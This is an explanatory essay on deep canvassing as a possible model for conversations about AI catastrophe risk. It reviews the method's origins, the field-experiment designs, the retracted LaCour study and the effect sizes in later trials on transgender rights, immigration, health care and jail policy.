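# Deep canvassing and nonjudgmental conversation as a model for discussing AI risk

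## What deep canvassing is and how its effects are measured

Deep canvassing is a structured conversation of about ten minutes, held on a doorstep or by phone or video. The canvasser asks for a person's view on a disputed subject, listens without judging it, and trades personal stories with them before making a case. Gay rights organizers in Los Angeles developed it after losing a vote on same-sex marriage in 2008, and campaigners have since used it on transgender rights, immigration and abortion. Political scientists have found in randomized field experiments that it shifts attitudes on some of these subjects by small amounts that can last for months.

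That record makes the method a candidate model for conversations about AI catastrophe risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control. Researchers do not appear to have run a randomized trial of deep canvassing on this subject. How far the results from other topics apply to it depends partly on what the method consists of and what the researchers measured.

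### Where the method came from

In November 2008, 52 percent of California voters approved Proposition 8, a ban on same-sex marriage. The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet, reported in 2024 that polls and focus groups had led gay rights groups to expect to defeat it. Dave Fleischer, an organizer who had been mobilizing voters for Barack Obama in Ohio, moved to Los Angeles and proposed to the Los Angeles LGBT Center that canvassers visit people who had voted for the ban and ask them why. The work became the Center's Leadership Lab, which Fleischer directed from 2010, according to the biography in College Commons' *David Fleischer*.

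In The New York Times' *How Do You Change Voters' Minds* (2016), Fleischer recalled that his team began with reasoned arguments and appeals to fairness, which "failed miserably". Asking voters about gay people they knew, and above all about their own marriages, seemed to work better. A voter who called marriage the most important thing in his life had given his own reason for wanting a gay friend to be able to marry. The team filmed conversations, studied the recordings and phoned voters again six to nine months later. Fleischer told The Assembly that these voters remembered their own stories and that the canvassers had been nice, but did not remember his story.

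Accounts differ widely on how many people were canvassed. Leading Change Network's *Deep Canvassing*, a summary of a 2018 training by Fleischer, gives the number as 100,000, while The Assembly's reporter wrote of thousands of conversations. The organizers developed the method by trial and error, judging each version by how voters responded in person. The psychological theory and the controlled trials came later.

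### One conversation, step by step

In February 2016 a reporter for The New York Times watched Fleischer knock on the door of a woman named Nancy on the west side of Los Angeles. He asked whether she would vote to include gay and transgender people in nondiscrimination laws, and how strongly she felt on a scale from zero to ten. Nancy, who had gay friends, said ten.

Many canvassers would have thanked her and left, but the Lab's trainers warn volunteers about "fake 10s", people who consider themselves opposed to discrimination but whose support gives way when an opponent appeals to fear. So Fleischer played her the opposition's favorite argument, a video in which a Houston minister talked about public bathrooms. When Fleischer asked for her rating again, she gave a five.

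Fleischer asked Nancy whether this was the first time she had thought about transgender people, and she said it was. He showed her a photograph of his friend Jackson, a transgender man, and told her about a waiter who had demeaned Jackson in a restaurant. Then he asked whether people had ever judged her unfairly. She described the racism she had met after moving from Central America, but without much feeling, and she brushed off his questions about how it had affected her. Fleischer talked about feeling different in the small, conservative Ohio town where he grew up. When he came back to her experience, she said it had felt terrible. He asked if she saw a connection between that and how she wanted to treat transgender people. She answered that she saw them as she saw herself, and her last rating was a ten.

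The political scientists Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, describe a more standardized sequence, which canvassers followed in 2018 when they talked to voters about unauthorized immigrants:

1. The canvasser asks for the person's view of a policy (the first rating) and what considerations the person sees on each side.
2. The two exchange stories about immigrants they know. A canvasser who is an immigrant tells his or her own.
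3. The canvasser asks about a time when someone showed the person compassion when he or she really needed it.
4. Open questions invite the person to connect that memory with the situation of immigrants, and to say aloud what follows from it.
5. The canvasser addresses common misconceptions and explains why he or she supports the policy.
6. The canvasser asks whether the conversation has changed the person's view, and why. This is the point at which Fleischer took Nancy's last number.

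Throughout, the canvasser shows interest and expresses no negative judgment, even of hostile remarks. Kalla and Broockman call the core steps, 2 to 4, the nonjudgmental exchange of narratives. The organizers spent about six weeks trying out versions of the prompts on voters outside the trial. They dropped a question about a time when the voter had shown compassion to someone else, because canvassers felt it brought out less understanding of what immigrants go through.

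In an interview for The Campaign Workshop's *7 Questions on Deep Canvassing*, Fleischer described how ordinary campaigns send volunteers out to recite a script exactly as written, in the belief that the right words will change the voter's mind. The journalist Brian Resnick adds in *How to talk someone out of bigotry* that those words are typically facts and statistics in favor of the cause. Deep canvassers also have a script and arguments, but they hold the arguments back until the voter has done a good deal of the talking. This takes longer, and in the 2018 trial, voters who came to the door talked for an average of 11 minutes when canvassers used the full script, compared with 5 minutes when they used a version with the same arguments but no exchange of stories.

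### Why it might work

Drawing on laboratory psychology, Kalla and Broockman suggest that argument often fails because yielding threatens a person's self-image. People who change their minds have to admit they were wrong. Their old view may also be tied to something they are proud of, such as membership of a party. And people persuaded by a stranger may feel manipulated, even when the stranger is right. A canvasser who shows disapproval makes all of this worse and gives the voter a motive to defend the view instead of examining it.

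On this account, stories provoke less resistance than claims do. A voter who is told that immigrants are only a small share of the population can easily reply that they will still compete for jobs. A story about one immigrant contains no such claim to dispute, and people absorbed in a story tend to be less critical while they listen. Psychologists have also found that audiences take stories more as entertainment than as attempts to persuade. That finding seems less applicable to doorstep conversations than to television dramas, because the voter knows that the canvasser came to talk about a law.

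Listening makes its own contribution to persuasion. Kalla and Broockman draw on work by the psychologists Guy Itzchakov, Avraham Kluger and Dotan Castro on high-quality listening, which is attentive, comprehending and nonjudgmental in a way the speaker can perceive. A person who feels respected has less to defend and can more easily concede that the other side has a point. Saying the point aloud makes it partly the person's own, and people rarely feel threatened by their own opinions. Psychologists call this self-persuasion, and it is why canvassers ask what follows from a story instead of explaining it. The compassion question is meant more specifically to prompt analogic perspective-taking, in which a person understands someone else's situation by recalling a parallel experience.

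The theory is plausible, but it was devised to explain a method that organizers had already built, and its proponents have revised it. When Broockman and Kalla published their first trial in 2016, they pointed to perspective-taking and effortful thinking as explanations. By 2019 their explanation centered on the nonjudgmental exchange of narratives, and they argued that analogic perspective-taking was not necessary. Emile Bruneau, a neuroscientist who studied conflict between groups and was not involved in the trials, told Resnick that the change still lacked a theoretical explanation, which made it difficult to apply the approach in other settings. Kalla and Broockman left open whether the method would work on topics where personal stories are harder to tell and draw out, such as climate change. AI catastrophe looks harder still, since nobody has lived through one.

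### How a trial isolates the effect

People who open the door to a canvasser and stay to talk probably differ from those who don't, so a survey comparing the two groups would mix the effect of the conversation with those existing differences. Random assignment solves this problem in principle, but it creates a practical one because most of the people assigned to a conversation never have it.

Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017), in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, show how much low contact rates increase the sample an experiment needs. If canvassers reach one in five of the people on their list and move those people by 5 percentage points, the average for the whole list moves by 1 point. Detecting a difference that small takes about 80,000 survey responses, compared with 3,200 if canvassers could reach everyone.

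The 2018 immigration trial shows how the practices in their remedy fit together. The researchers first mailed 217,600 registered voters an invitation to an online survey, which they presented as the first in a series, without mentioning canvassing. They then randomly assigned the 7,870 people who answered, household by household, to the full conversation, the shorter one without stories, or a placebo conversation of about a minute on an unrelated subject (news consumption, gun violence or housing, depending on the place). Canvassers confirmed each person's identity before the scripts diverged. They reached 2,374 people, whom the researchers invited to follow-up surveys that began four days, 30 days and three to six months later. The main outcome was an index combining thirteen questions on immigration policy and on prejudice.

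The placebo conversation looks like a waste of a canvasser's time. Its purpose is to identify the people in the comparison group who also answer the door, so that the researchers can compare like with like and ignore everyone whom nobody reached. The gain in precision is large. Write N for the number of people assigned, A for the share whom canvassers reach and σ² for the variance of the outcome. The variance of the estimated effect on people reached is then roughly

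- 4σ² / (N × A²) without a placebo,
- 4σ² / (N × A) with one.

When canvassers reach a quarter of the list, the placebo cuts the variance to a quarter of what it was.

The baseline survey makes estimates more precise, because people's earlier answers predict their later ones and researchers can subtract the predictable part. If the baseline accounts for a share ρ² of the variation in later answers, subtracting it multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ². In a trial on abortion attitudes that Broockman and colleagues ran in 2015, ρ² was 0.81, which leaves less than a fifth of the variance. The baseline also lets researchers check whether the canvass caused certain kinds of people to stop answering surveys, a bias that is otherwise hard to see.

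In that trial, volunteers had to contact only about 450 voters. With a conventional design, they would have had to contact about 46,000 to get the same precision, which would have taken more than a decade at the same pace. If trials couldn't use such small samples, there would probably be very little experimental evidence on deep canvassing.

### Reading the numbers

Researchers report the results as a standardized effect, d. It is the difference between the average of the treated group and the average of the comparison group, divided by the standard deviation of the outcome:

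d = (treated average − comparison average) / standard deviation

Kalla and Broockman report an effect of d = 0.08, or 0.08 standard deviations, for the full conversation about immigration. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a shift of this size moves a person from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to about the 53rd.

The d of 0.08 is a distance along a scale, though it is easy to misread as 8 percent of people changing their minds. Practitioners do publish percentages of that kind. Immigration Strategic Messaging Project's *Deep Canvass Deep Change* (2019) puts the share of voters who change their minds on immigration policies after a conversation at 8 percent, which counts people who cross a line. The same d can correspond to quite different percentages, depending on where the line falls and how many people are close to it.

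The 0.08 is an intent-to-treat effect, or ITT. In these trials the ITT is the average effect on everyone assigned to the conversation whom canvassers reached, including people who said "not interested" and shut the door. (In general usage, and in the 2017 design paper, the term covers everyone assigned, whether or not anyone reached them.) People who shut the door dilute the average. The complier average causal effect, or CACE, corrects for this by estimating the effect on those who actually entered the conversation, which Kalla and Broockman define as getting as far as the first rating. The two are linked by simple division:

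CACE = ITT / share of those reached who entered the conversation

For the immigration trial, Kalla and Broockman report a CACE of 0.12. Dividing 0.08 by 0.12 gives 0.67, so about two thirds of the people reached must have entered the conversation. For example, if 100 people come to the door, 67 stay and shift by 0.12 on average, and the other 33 leave and do not shift, the average shift over all 100 is 0.08.

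Both published figures are rounded, and they are consistent with anywhere from 60 to 74 percent of the people reached having begun the conversation. According to the canvassers' records, about 70 percent of those reached finished the whole conversation. The share who began it must be at least that high, so it is probably near the top of the range or slightly above it.

A campaign that wants to know the average effect per opened door needs the ITT. Someone planning a talk with a willing friend might use the CACE instead, but it assumes that conversations that ended before the first rating had no effect. It also estimates the effect on people who agree to talk to a canvasser and then fill in surveys for months, and the friend may not be like them.

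### Why the rating at the door is weaker evidence

Nancy's rating was ten at both the start and the end of the conversation. A campaign that compared those two ratings would record no change. One that started from her rating after the video would record a gain of five, but that gain only reversed a drop the canvasser had caused. Fleischer was confident that her final ten could withstand the opposition's message. He may have been right, but the doorstep conversation couldn't show whether he was.

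The second rating has no comparison group, so we can't know what the person would have answered after a pleasant ten-minute conversation about something else. The person gives the rating face to face, to someone who has just been kind to them and plainly hopes for a higher number. They give it minutes after the conversation, when even a short-lived effect would be strongest. Only people who stay to the end of the conversation give a second rating.

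Canvassers' own estimates have the same weakness. Melanie Mitchell, who canvassed on abortion in North Carolina in 2024, told The Assembly that she had shifted the views of about 20 people after knocking on more than 3,000 doors over about four months. That is a modest claim, but it still rests on what people said to her face. Amy Cookson of Planned Parenthood of Northern New England was more confident, telling KFF Health News that her group had found deep canvassing an effective way to change minds on abortion. In the 2015 Los Angeles trial, the estimated effect of an abortion canvass was almost exactly zero. The trial does not refute Cookson, who was describing a different program in a different state, but it does show that about ten minutes of personal conversation can produce no measurable change in later surveys.

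A later survey can mislead too, if respondents guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which is called a demand effect. To reduce this risk, researchers hide the link between the survey and the visit, partly by placing the questions on the subject among many others. In the abortion trial, the survey carried the name of the University of California, Berkeley, while the canvassers came from the Los Angeles LGBT Center. In the immigration trial, Kalla and Broockman read respondents' open comments and debriefed the canvassers for signs that anyone had made the connection, and found none.

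They also point to the conversations that failed. If people were just telling researchers what they wanted to hear, the abortion canvass should have produced an effect too, as should the short immigration script, in which canvassers made their aim just as plain. The argument is good but incomplete, because a voter might feel more loyalty to a stranger after eleven minutes of exchanging personal stories than after five minutes of talking points.

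A placebo group does not make the sample representative or show whether people's behavior changes. Fewer than 4 percent of the voters invited to the immigration trial completed its first survey, and those who stayed to the end were somewhat older, whiter and more politically active than the people on the mailing list. When Kalla and Broockman reweighted the sample to correct for this, the estimates typically rose, but weighting can only correct for traits that researchers can observe. The outcomes are also questionnaire answers, and Kalla and Broockman left for later research whether a person who shifts by 0.08 or 0.12 on an index goes on to vote differently or treat anyone differently.

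## The fabricated study of 2014 and the Miami experiment

The first trial of deep canvassing to become widely known appeared in the journal *Science* in December 2014. *Science* retracted it less than six months later, after David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, two graduate students who had hoped to build on the study, found strong evidence that its first author had invented the survey data. Broockman and Kalla were already preparing their own trial in Miami, and they published the results in 2016.

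### What LaCour and Green claimed

Michael LaCour was a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his co-author Donald Green was a prominent political scientist at Columbia University. *When contact changes minds* (LaCour and Green, 2014) described a randomized trial covering 972 voters, in which 22 gay and 19 straight canvassers from the Los Angeles LGBT Center talked to voters about same-sex marriage. LaCour and Green reported that both groups of canvassers seemed to produce large effects at first, but that only the gay canvassers' effects lasted through follow-up surveys at three weeks, six weeks and nine months. They added that the change spread to others in the same household, again only after a visit from a gay canvasser, and that a second experiment confirmed the results.

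This was far more than researchers had come to expect from political persuasion. Broockman told Chipman (2016), in *Fighting Transphobia in 10 Minutes*, that the effects of campaign mail and television advertisements typically fade within hours or days. Retraction Watch's *10 years after the downfall of a same-sex marriage canvassing study* (2025) quotes some of the headlines about the study, including Slate's "Cure Homophobia With This One Weird Trick!" Green's name also made the result more credible. Jon Krosnick, a Stanford psychologist who studies attitude change, later recalled that he had found the result implausible when a radio producer described it to him, but stopped doubting it when he saw that Green was the co-author. Gay rights campaigners in several countries used the study as a template.

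### How the evidence came apart

Broockman and Kalla admired the study, and in early 2015 they went through its data to plan the Miami trial. Broockman compared this to following a recipe, while most readers had only eaten the meal. They were surprised that voters' answers barely changed from one survey to the next. They were also surprised by the response rates. LaCour reported that more than 12 percent of the people he invited agreed to take part and that nearly 90 percent of those answered again later. Broockman and Kalla set their doubts aside and waited to see whether they could match these figures.

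In May 2015 they mailed invitations to 13,878 voters in Miami-Dade County, and after a week only about 100, less than 1 percent, had agreed to take part. Hoping to learn how LaCour had gotten a higher response rate, they contacted the survey firm they believed he had used. The firm had never heard of the project, had never employed the person they asked for, and could not have carried out much of the recruitment LaCour had described.

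They returned to the data that day, and Peter Aronow, a statistician at Yale, soon joined them. Broockman, Kalla and Aronow (2015) reported their findings in *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)*. Most of the findings concern a feeling thermometer, a question on which people rate their feelings toward a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

The first round of answers looked genuine, so Broockman suspected that LaCour had taken them from a real survey. An obvious candidate was the 2012 Cooperative Campaign Analysis Project (CCAP), a national survey that had asked the same question and that LaCour had used elsewhere in the paper. Kalla found a copy in the files of an unrelated article. The share of people at or below any given score differed by less than one percentage point between CCAP and LaCour's data. When the three researchers compared LaCour's data with other real samples, including the Californians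 within CCAP, the largest gap ranged from 6 to 28 points. LaCour had said that his participants were Los Angeles County voters, recruited partly through friends and family, so there was no reason for them to match a national sample so closely.

The later rounds looked wrong in a different way. People answering a thermometer question tend to pick round numbers, above all 50. In the second experiment's control group, 231 of 1,203 people chose exactly 50 in the first round, but only 34 of 1,039 did so in the second. Meanwhile the number at exactly 0 rose from 1 to 38. A simple recipe would produce both changes:

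later score = first score + random noise, cut off at 0 and 100

The noise moves scores away from 50. It also pushes some low scores below 0, and the cut-off then raises those to 0, so scores cluster there.

The correlations between rounds are consistent with the same method of fabrication. If someone generated each later round from the first, independently of the other, the correlation between the second and third rounds should be about the product of their correlations with the first, 0.972 × 0.959 = 0.932. In LaCour's file it was 0.931. Real opinions don't follow this pattern, because someone who has warmed to a group by the second survey will often still be warmer in the third. When Broockman and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 8.4 points to the CCAP answers, they got scores that were statistically indistinguishable from LaCour's third round.

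Broockman, Kalla and Aronow cautioned that no single irregularity was definitive. They also considered whether LaCour had posted the wrong file by mistake, perhaps one he had simulated for a course. To check, they ran the 2014 paper's analysis on the file and exactly reproduced one of the paper's main estimates, 6.8 points.

### The retraction and LaCour's reply

The three sent their report to Green on May 17, 2015, and he agreed that he should retract the paper unless LaCour could produce contrary evidence. When confronted over the next two days, LaCour confessed to falsely describing at least some of the data collection. Green asked *Science* for a retraction on May 19, writing that he was "deeply embarrassed", according to *Professor seeks retraction of Science article he co-authored* (Crary, 2015). Green had analyzed only the files LaCour gave him, and he later called his failure to verify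 the original survey data a serious mistake.

*Science* retracted the paper on May 28. *Editorial retraction* (McNutt, 2015) gave reasons that did not depend on the statistics. LaCour had claimed to pay participants and had named three funders, and his lawyer confirmed that both claims were false. The notice added that other researchers had found statistical irregularities and that LaCour had not produced the original data. LaCour did not agree to the retraction.

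LaCour replied the next day in a 23-page document. iMediaEthics' *Mike LaCour responds to Fabrication Claims against Same-Sex Marriage Study* reports that he apologized for misrepresenting the payments and the funding, and said he had raffled computers and other Apple products instead of paying cash. One of the grants he had listed, from the Ford Foundation, did not exist. The Daily Bruin's *Graduate student responds to allegations of falsifying data in study* (2015) reports that he told The New York Times he had lied about funding to gain credibility because some colleagues doubted his work.

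LaCour conceded nothing on the main charge. He said he had destroyed the raw data because university rules required it, and that his critics had not matched his response rate because they had not copied his recruitment method. He also accused them of comparing his data with the wrong CCAP question and then altering the answers to improve the match. Broockman and his co-authors stood by their report. Even if LaCour was right about the CCAP question, that would not explain why his later rounds looked like the first round plus noise, or why the survey firm had never heard of him. He could have settled the matter by naming a few people who had answered his surveys, but he refused, citing confidentiality.

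### The Miami experiment

In December 2014 Miami-Dade County made it illegal to discriminate against transgender people in jobs, housing and businesses open to the public. Local campaigners feared a backlash and a vote to repeal the law. In June 2015 volunteers and staff from the Los Angeles LGBT Center and SAVE, a South Florida gay and transgender rights group, went door to door to talk with voters, and Broockman and Kalla measured the effect.

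The trial followed the placebo design already described. Broockman and Kalla mailed 68,378 registered voters an invitation to an online survey, and 1,825 answered. They randomly assigned 913 of these people to a conversation about transgender rights and 912 to one about recycling, keeping members of the same household together. The 56 canvassers, 15 of whom identified as transgender, reached 501 people across the two groups. Broockman and Kalla invited all 501 to further surveys that began three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months later. At three months, 385 responded.

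The conversations lasted about ten minutes. Canvassers told voters that they might have to decide whether to keep the law, asked for their views and played a video with arguments on both sides. They explained what "transgender" means, and canvassers who were transgender said so. Then they asked voters about a time when others had judged them negatively for being different, and encouraged them to see a parallel with what transgender people go through. They finished by asking whether the exercise had changed the voters' minds.

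Broockman and Kalla published the results in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016). In all four follow-up surveys, people in the transgender-rights group were more accepting of transgender people than those in the recycling group. The difference was about 10 points on the feeling thermometer. The effect held among Democrats and Republicans, among people who started out more and less accepting than average, and whether or not the canvasser was transgender.

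The results on the law were less straightforward. The researchers measured support for it on a scale from −3 to +3.

| Survey | Wording of the question | Difference between groups | t statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days and 3 weeks | "Transgender" undefined | No difference found | – |
| 6 weeks | "Transgender" defined | 0.36 | 2.20 |
| 6 weeks, after an opposing advertisement | "Transgender" defined | 0.40 | 1.77 |
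| 3 months | "Transgender" defined | 0.30 | 1.94 |

After two surveys found no effect on support for the law, Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group did not know the word "transgender" and so could not connect the question with their feelings about transgender people. People in the other group had heard a definition at the door. The researchers added a definition to the question from the six-week survey onward. They registered their reasoning before running that survey, which makes the change more credible than a reinterpretation of finished results. Still, the effect on support for the law appeared only after they reworded the question, and a skeptic could reasonably want to see it again in a trial that used the new wording from the start.

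In the six-week survey, the researchers also showed each respondent one of three attack advertisements from real campaigns against similar laws and asked about the law again. Support dropped in both groups, but the gap between them remained. By three months, both groups had returned to their levels of support from before the advertisement. *Brief, face-to-face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says* (Akpan, 2016) reports that Elizabeth Paluck, a Princeton psychologist who took no part in the study, considered this a strong test, saying that fragile changes should have reversed.

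The statistical support for this result is weaker than her comment suggests. Broockman and Kalla judged the last two differences in the table with one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction. Under the more usual two-tailed test, a result needs a t statistic of about 1.96 to be statistically significant, and both fall short. The evidence that the conversations reduced prejudice is much stronger, with a t statistic of 4.03.

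### How large the effect was

Broockman described the thermometer result to Chipman as "about a decade and a half of change in 10 minutes". He was comparing the 10-point difference with the 8.5-point warming in Americans' average feelings toward gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012. The comparison is accurate, but the first figure is an experimental effect on a few hundred survey volunteers, and the second is a national trend in feelings about a different group.

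The effect looks more modest when standardized. In a later table, Kalla and Broockman put the Miami effect at 0.16 standard deviations for everyone who came to the door (the ITT) and 0.22 for those who entered the conversation (the CACE). If attitudes follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.16 moves a person from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The thermometer was probably among the more responsive questions. In the CCAP-like scores that LaCour posted, feelings toward gay people had a standard deviation of about 28 points. If feelings toward transgender people vary about as much, a 10-point difference is roughly 0.35 standard deviations.

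Press reports presented the result as a count of people. Akpan wrote that one in ten voters had shifted their attitudes, and also reported the 10-point rise on the thermometer in the same article. These are different claims, because an average rise of 10 points could mean that everyone warmed by 10 points, or that one person in five warmed by 50 and the rest did not move.

To convert the standardized effect into a number of people, we have to assume where the line between opposing and supporting a law falls. The number is largest if the line is in the middle of the bell curve. In that case, an effect of 0.22 moves a net 9 people in 100 from opposing the law to supporting it, and an effect of 0.16 moves 6. So "one in ten" is slightly high for people who had the conversation, and too high for everyone who opened the door.

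### Whether the data were real and whether the method works

The conversations LaCour claimed to have studied did take place. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *In the Drive to Prove Results, a Los Angeles Charity Gets Snagged* (2015), the Leadership Lab deployed about 1,000 volunteers and divided voters into treatment, placebo and control groups as designed, but LaCour never surveyed them. Dave Fleischer, who ran the Lab, found it shocking that LaCour "didn't just measure". Because he didn't, the effect of those conversations is unknown. The fraud is therefore not evidence against deep canvassing, nor does the Miami result show that LaCour was right, though people often draw one of these conclusions.

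Broockman and Kalla made the same distinction in *Science advances incrementally*, a Retraction Watch interview about the Miami trial. They said the retraction had left the hypothesis unproven but had not disproved it. The interviewer's introduction overstated the Miami result by saying that the new paper suggested the 2014 findings were correct. LaCour's central claim had been that only gay canvassers produced lasting change, but in Miami it made little difference whether the canvasser was transgender. The trial also covered a different subject and produced no evidence about same-sex marriage.

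Given this history, readers might also ask whether the Miami data were real. Broockman and Kalla published their data and code, and the study's funders asked Gabriel Lenz, a political scientist at Berkeley, to confirm that the two had collected the data. Lenz was one of their professors, so he was not a complete outsider, but nobody had made this check on LaCour.

### What one trial in Miami could show

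The trial is good evidence that a ten-minute conversation reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months among its participants. But only 2.7 percent of invited voters answered the first survey, and the follow-up results come from about 400 of those respondents, all in one county. They may not be typical of Miami voters, let alone of people elsewhere.

A sample this small also leaves the size of the effect uncertain. With a t statistic of 4.03, the margin of error is about half the estimate, so an ITT of 0.16 is compatible with a true effect from about 0.08 to 0.24. First trials that find clear effects tend to overestimate them, since researchers are more likely to detect an effect when chance has enlarged it. Later trials by the same researchers found effects of 0.08 or less, at or below the bottom of that range.

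The Lab had spent years refining its conversations, so a group that copied its script might do worse. The evidence on this is mixed. Broockman and Kalla reported that first-time canvassers were effective, but Broockman told Chipman that more experienced ones seemed to do better.

The topic may have mattered as much as the canvassers. In their paper, Broockman and Kalla acknowledged that attitudes toward transgender people might be less entrenched than attitudes toward racial minorities or gay people. Broockman suggested to Chipman that many people hold political views they have absorbed without much thought, and that a friendly conversation at the door may be the first time they really decide. If he is right, the method should work best on questions people have not yet settled. He also noted that researchers had found no effect in a similar trial on abortion, which Americans have argued about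 for decades.

The trial also could not show which part of the conversation changed people's attitudes. Broockman and Kalla designed it around perspective-taking, but everyone in the transgender-rights group was offered a definition, a video, questions, stories and a friendly listener, while the recycling group got none of these. Kalla and Broockman later acknowledged that the effect could have come from something as simple as basic information about who transgender people are. This matters for anyone hoping to use the method on AI risk, because a conversation that works by explaining an unfamiliar subject needs a different script from one that works by drawing out a painful memory. To tell these apart, researchers would have to compare conversations that differ in only one part.

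## Later field experiments and the size of the effect

After Miami, Kalla and Broockman ran three larger experiments that varied the conversation itself. In them, 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 voters in seven parts of the United States. The conversations changed attitudes again, but at most half as much as in Miami. Trials on other subjects have had mixed results, and only one of them is by researchers other than Broockman and Kalla.

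### Three experiments in seven places

The immigration experiment took place in central Tennessee and in Fresno and Orange Counties, California, between August and October 2018. Canvassers reached 2,374 people, of whom 1,384 completed the last survey, on average four and a half months after the visit. The midterm elections were approaching, and Donald Trump was warning voters about a caravan of migrants on its way to the Mexican border, so people were hearing many competing messages about immigration.

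The full conversation's overall effect of 0.08 is an average over the three follow-up surveys. The effect on policy views was 0.11 after a week, 0.06 after a month and 0.08 in the last survey. The effects on prejudice were 0.07, 0.07 and 0.05, the last of which just missed statistical significance.

The shorter version without stories had an effect of 0.02, which Kalla and Broockman could not distinguish from zero. The difference between the two versions, 0.06, was statistically significant. This is good evidence that exchanging stories had an effect beyond that of a polite visit and a set of arguments. It does not show whether the added effect came from the stories or from the listening that accompanied them. A 2025 trial of listening addressed that question.

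Kalla and Broockman also converted the results into percentages, an analysis they had not planned in advance. On average, 29 percent of the placebo group strongly supported each policy, compared with 33 percent of the full-conversation group. When they counted everyone who supported a policy at all, the gain was only 2.2 percentage points and fell just short of statistical significance. Part of the change was therefore lukewarm supporters becoming firm ones, which helps a campaign but does not add to its number of supporters.

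As in Miami, canvassers did not have to belong to the group being discussed to have an effect. The effect was 0.12 for immigrant canvassers and 0.08 for non-immigrants, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The conversations also worked on Republicans.

The other two experiments dealt with transgender people and took place earlier, in 2016, in Atlanta, Cleveland, Jacksonville and Scottsdale. For the door-to-door experiment, Kalla and Broockman mailed 324,620 invitations and assigned 8,456 people to groups, of whom canvassers reached 1,858. In one group, canvassers and voters traded stories and watched a video. In the video, a transgender woman described how a restaurant manager had tried to make her use the men's restroom until other customers stepped in. Another group watched and discussed the video, but the canvassers neither told stories nor asked for any. A placebo group talked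 about banning plastic bags.

Both versions had an effect of 0.08. According to the canvassers' records, 69 percent of voters who began the full conversation told a story of their own, compared with 12 percent of those who began the video version. So a voter may not need to tell a story for the conversation to work. Kalla and Broockman were cautious about this conclusion because their estimate of the difference between the versions was too imprecise to rule out a meaningful gap. As in Miami, they showed people an opposing advertisement during the follow-up surveys, and the effects were about the same afterward.

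The phone experiment used people in the same four areas whom the canvassers had not reached or who lived too far away. Of the 13,767 people assigned, callers reached 2,637. Those in the treatment group talked for 6.6 minutes on average, and the effect was 0.04, half the effect at the door. Much of this difference seems to come from people hanging up. Among those who gave a first rating, the effect was 0.08 by phone and 0.10 at the door.

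The last surveys in both transgender experiments came one month after the conversation, so only the immigration experiment supports the claim that these smaller effects last for months.

### Abortion, health care and a presidential election

The most prominent failure is the 2015 abortion canvass in Los Angeles, which Kalla and Broockman cite as a case in which the stories did not persuade. That reading is reasonable, but the trial had only about 450 voters. Its margin of error is roughly 0.08 standard deviations even after adjusting for the baseline survey, and larger if some voters skipped the later surveys. The near-zero result rules out an effect as large as the one in Miami, but it can't confidently rule out an effect of 0.08 standard deviations.

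In the spring of 2019 People's Action, a national network of community organizations, tried the method in rural areas and small towns in Michigan, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. According to its *Building a Bigger We* (2020), paid canvassers first asked people about universal health care and then about including undocumented immigrants in it. Canvassers and voters traded stories about immigrants they knew and times they had needed care or support. The canvassers then argued that immigrants do not cause scarcity and that, like other people, they suffer when wealth is concentrated in a few hands. They also pointed out contradictions in what the voter had told them before answering objections.

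Kalla and Broockman evaluated the campaign in a randomized trial. They mailed 369,319 invitations, 8,925 people completed the first survey, and canvassers contacted 2,838. Some voters heard a version without the stories about needing care, and others had a placebo conversation about a subject such as the minimum wage. People's Action reported about eight new supporters of including undocumented immigrants in public health programs for every 100 conversations, and said the change lasted at least five months. Support for giving undocumented immigrants food stamps, which the canvassers had not mentioned, also rose by five new supporters per 100 conversations.

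Eight in 100 is a large effect by the standards of this research. If opinion follows a bell curve and half of people support the policy, it corresponds to a shift of about 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.12 for people who entered the 2018 immigration conversation. But the first figure measures support for the policy that canvassers argued for at the door, while the second averages answers to thirteen questions, several of them about things nobody had discussed.

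In its report, People's Action described a drop in Trump's approval rating as "suggestive evidence", but its press release, *"Deep canvassing" model counters anti-immigrant narratives, cuts Trump support*, presented the drop as a finding of two percentage points. The press release also quoted the organization's director calling the model "a game-changer".

The following year People's Action used the method by phone to win votes for Joe Biden. According to its September summary of the results (People's Action, 2020), researchers mailed letters to 460,000 voters and surveyed those who responded in May and again in June. In July canvassers tried to call everyone who had answered both surveys, and completed 695 conversations. They asked people about their experiences of care and their stake in the election, and told a story about Biden. Using a survey conducted an average of six days later, the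 researchers estimated that the canvassing increased Biden's margin over Trump by 3.1 points (p = 0.03).

The canvassers tried to call everybody, so this was not a randomized trial. Kalla and Broockman instead used difference in differences, which subtracts the change over time in a comparison group from the change among people who had the conversation. This removes any fixed difference between the groups. But people willing to spend time on the phone with a Biden canvasser in July may already have been warming to him, and the estimated effect of the call would then include some of that change. People's Action also announced an effect of 8.5 points among independent women. There were fewer than 700 conversations in total, so that subgroup must have been small and the figure very uncertain.

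### Jail policy in Los Angeles

In *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti‐Carceral Attitudes?*, other researchers, Brock‐Petroshius and Gilens (2025), ran a randomized trial with a placebo group to test two conversations in favor of putting fewer people in jail. In one, canvassers talked about racism against Black people in the criminal legal system, and in the other they left race out. The trial concerned Measure J. According to a Russell Sage Foundation description of the planned study, Los Angeles County voters passed the measure in November 2020 to set aside 10 percent of the county's unrestricted funds for community resources and alternatives to incarceration.

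Brock-Petroshius and Gilens found that both conversations increased support for the policy a week later. The effects weakened after people encountered a counter-message, and they had also weakened by six months. In Miami and the four-city experiment, by contrast, an opposing advertisement barely changed the effects.

One possible reason is the subject, because opponents can easily frighten people about crime. Another is timing, since people in the earlier trials answered questions soon after seeing an advertisement in the survey. The Los Angeles results also include answers from two months after the canvass, when people had both a fading memory of the conversation and a message from the sheriff's department to weigh.

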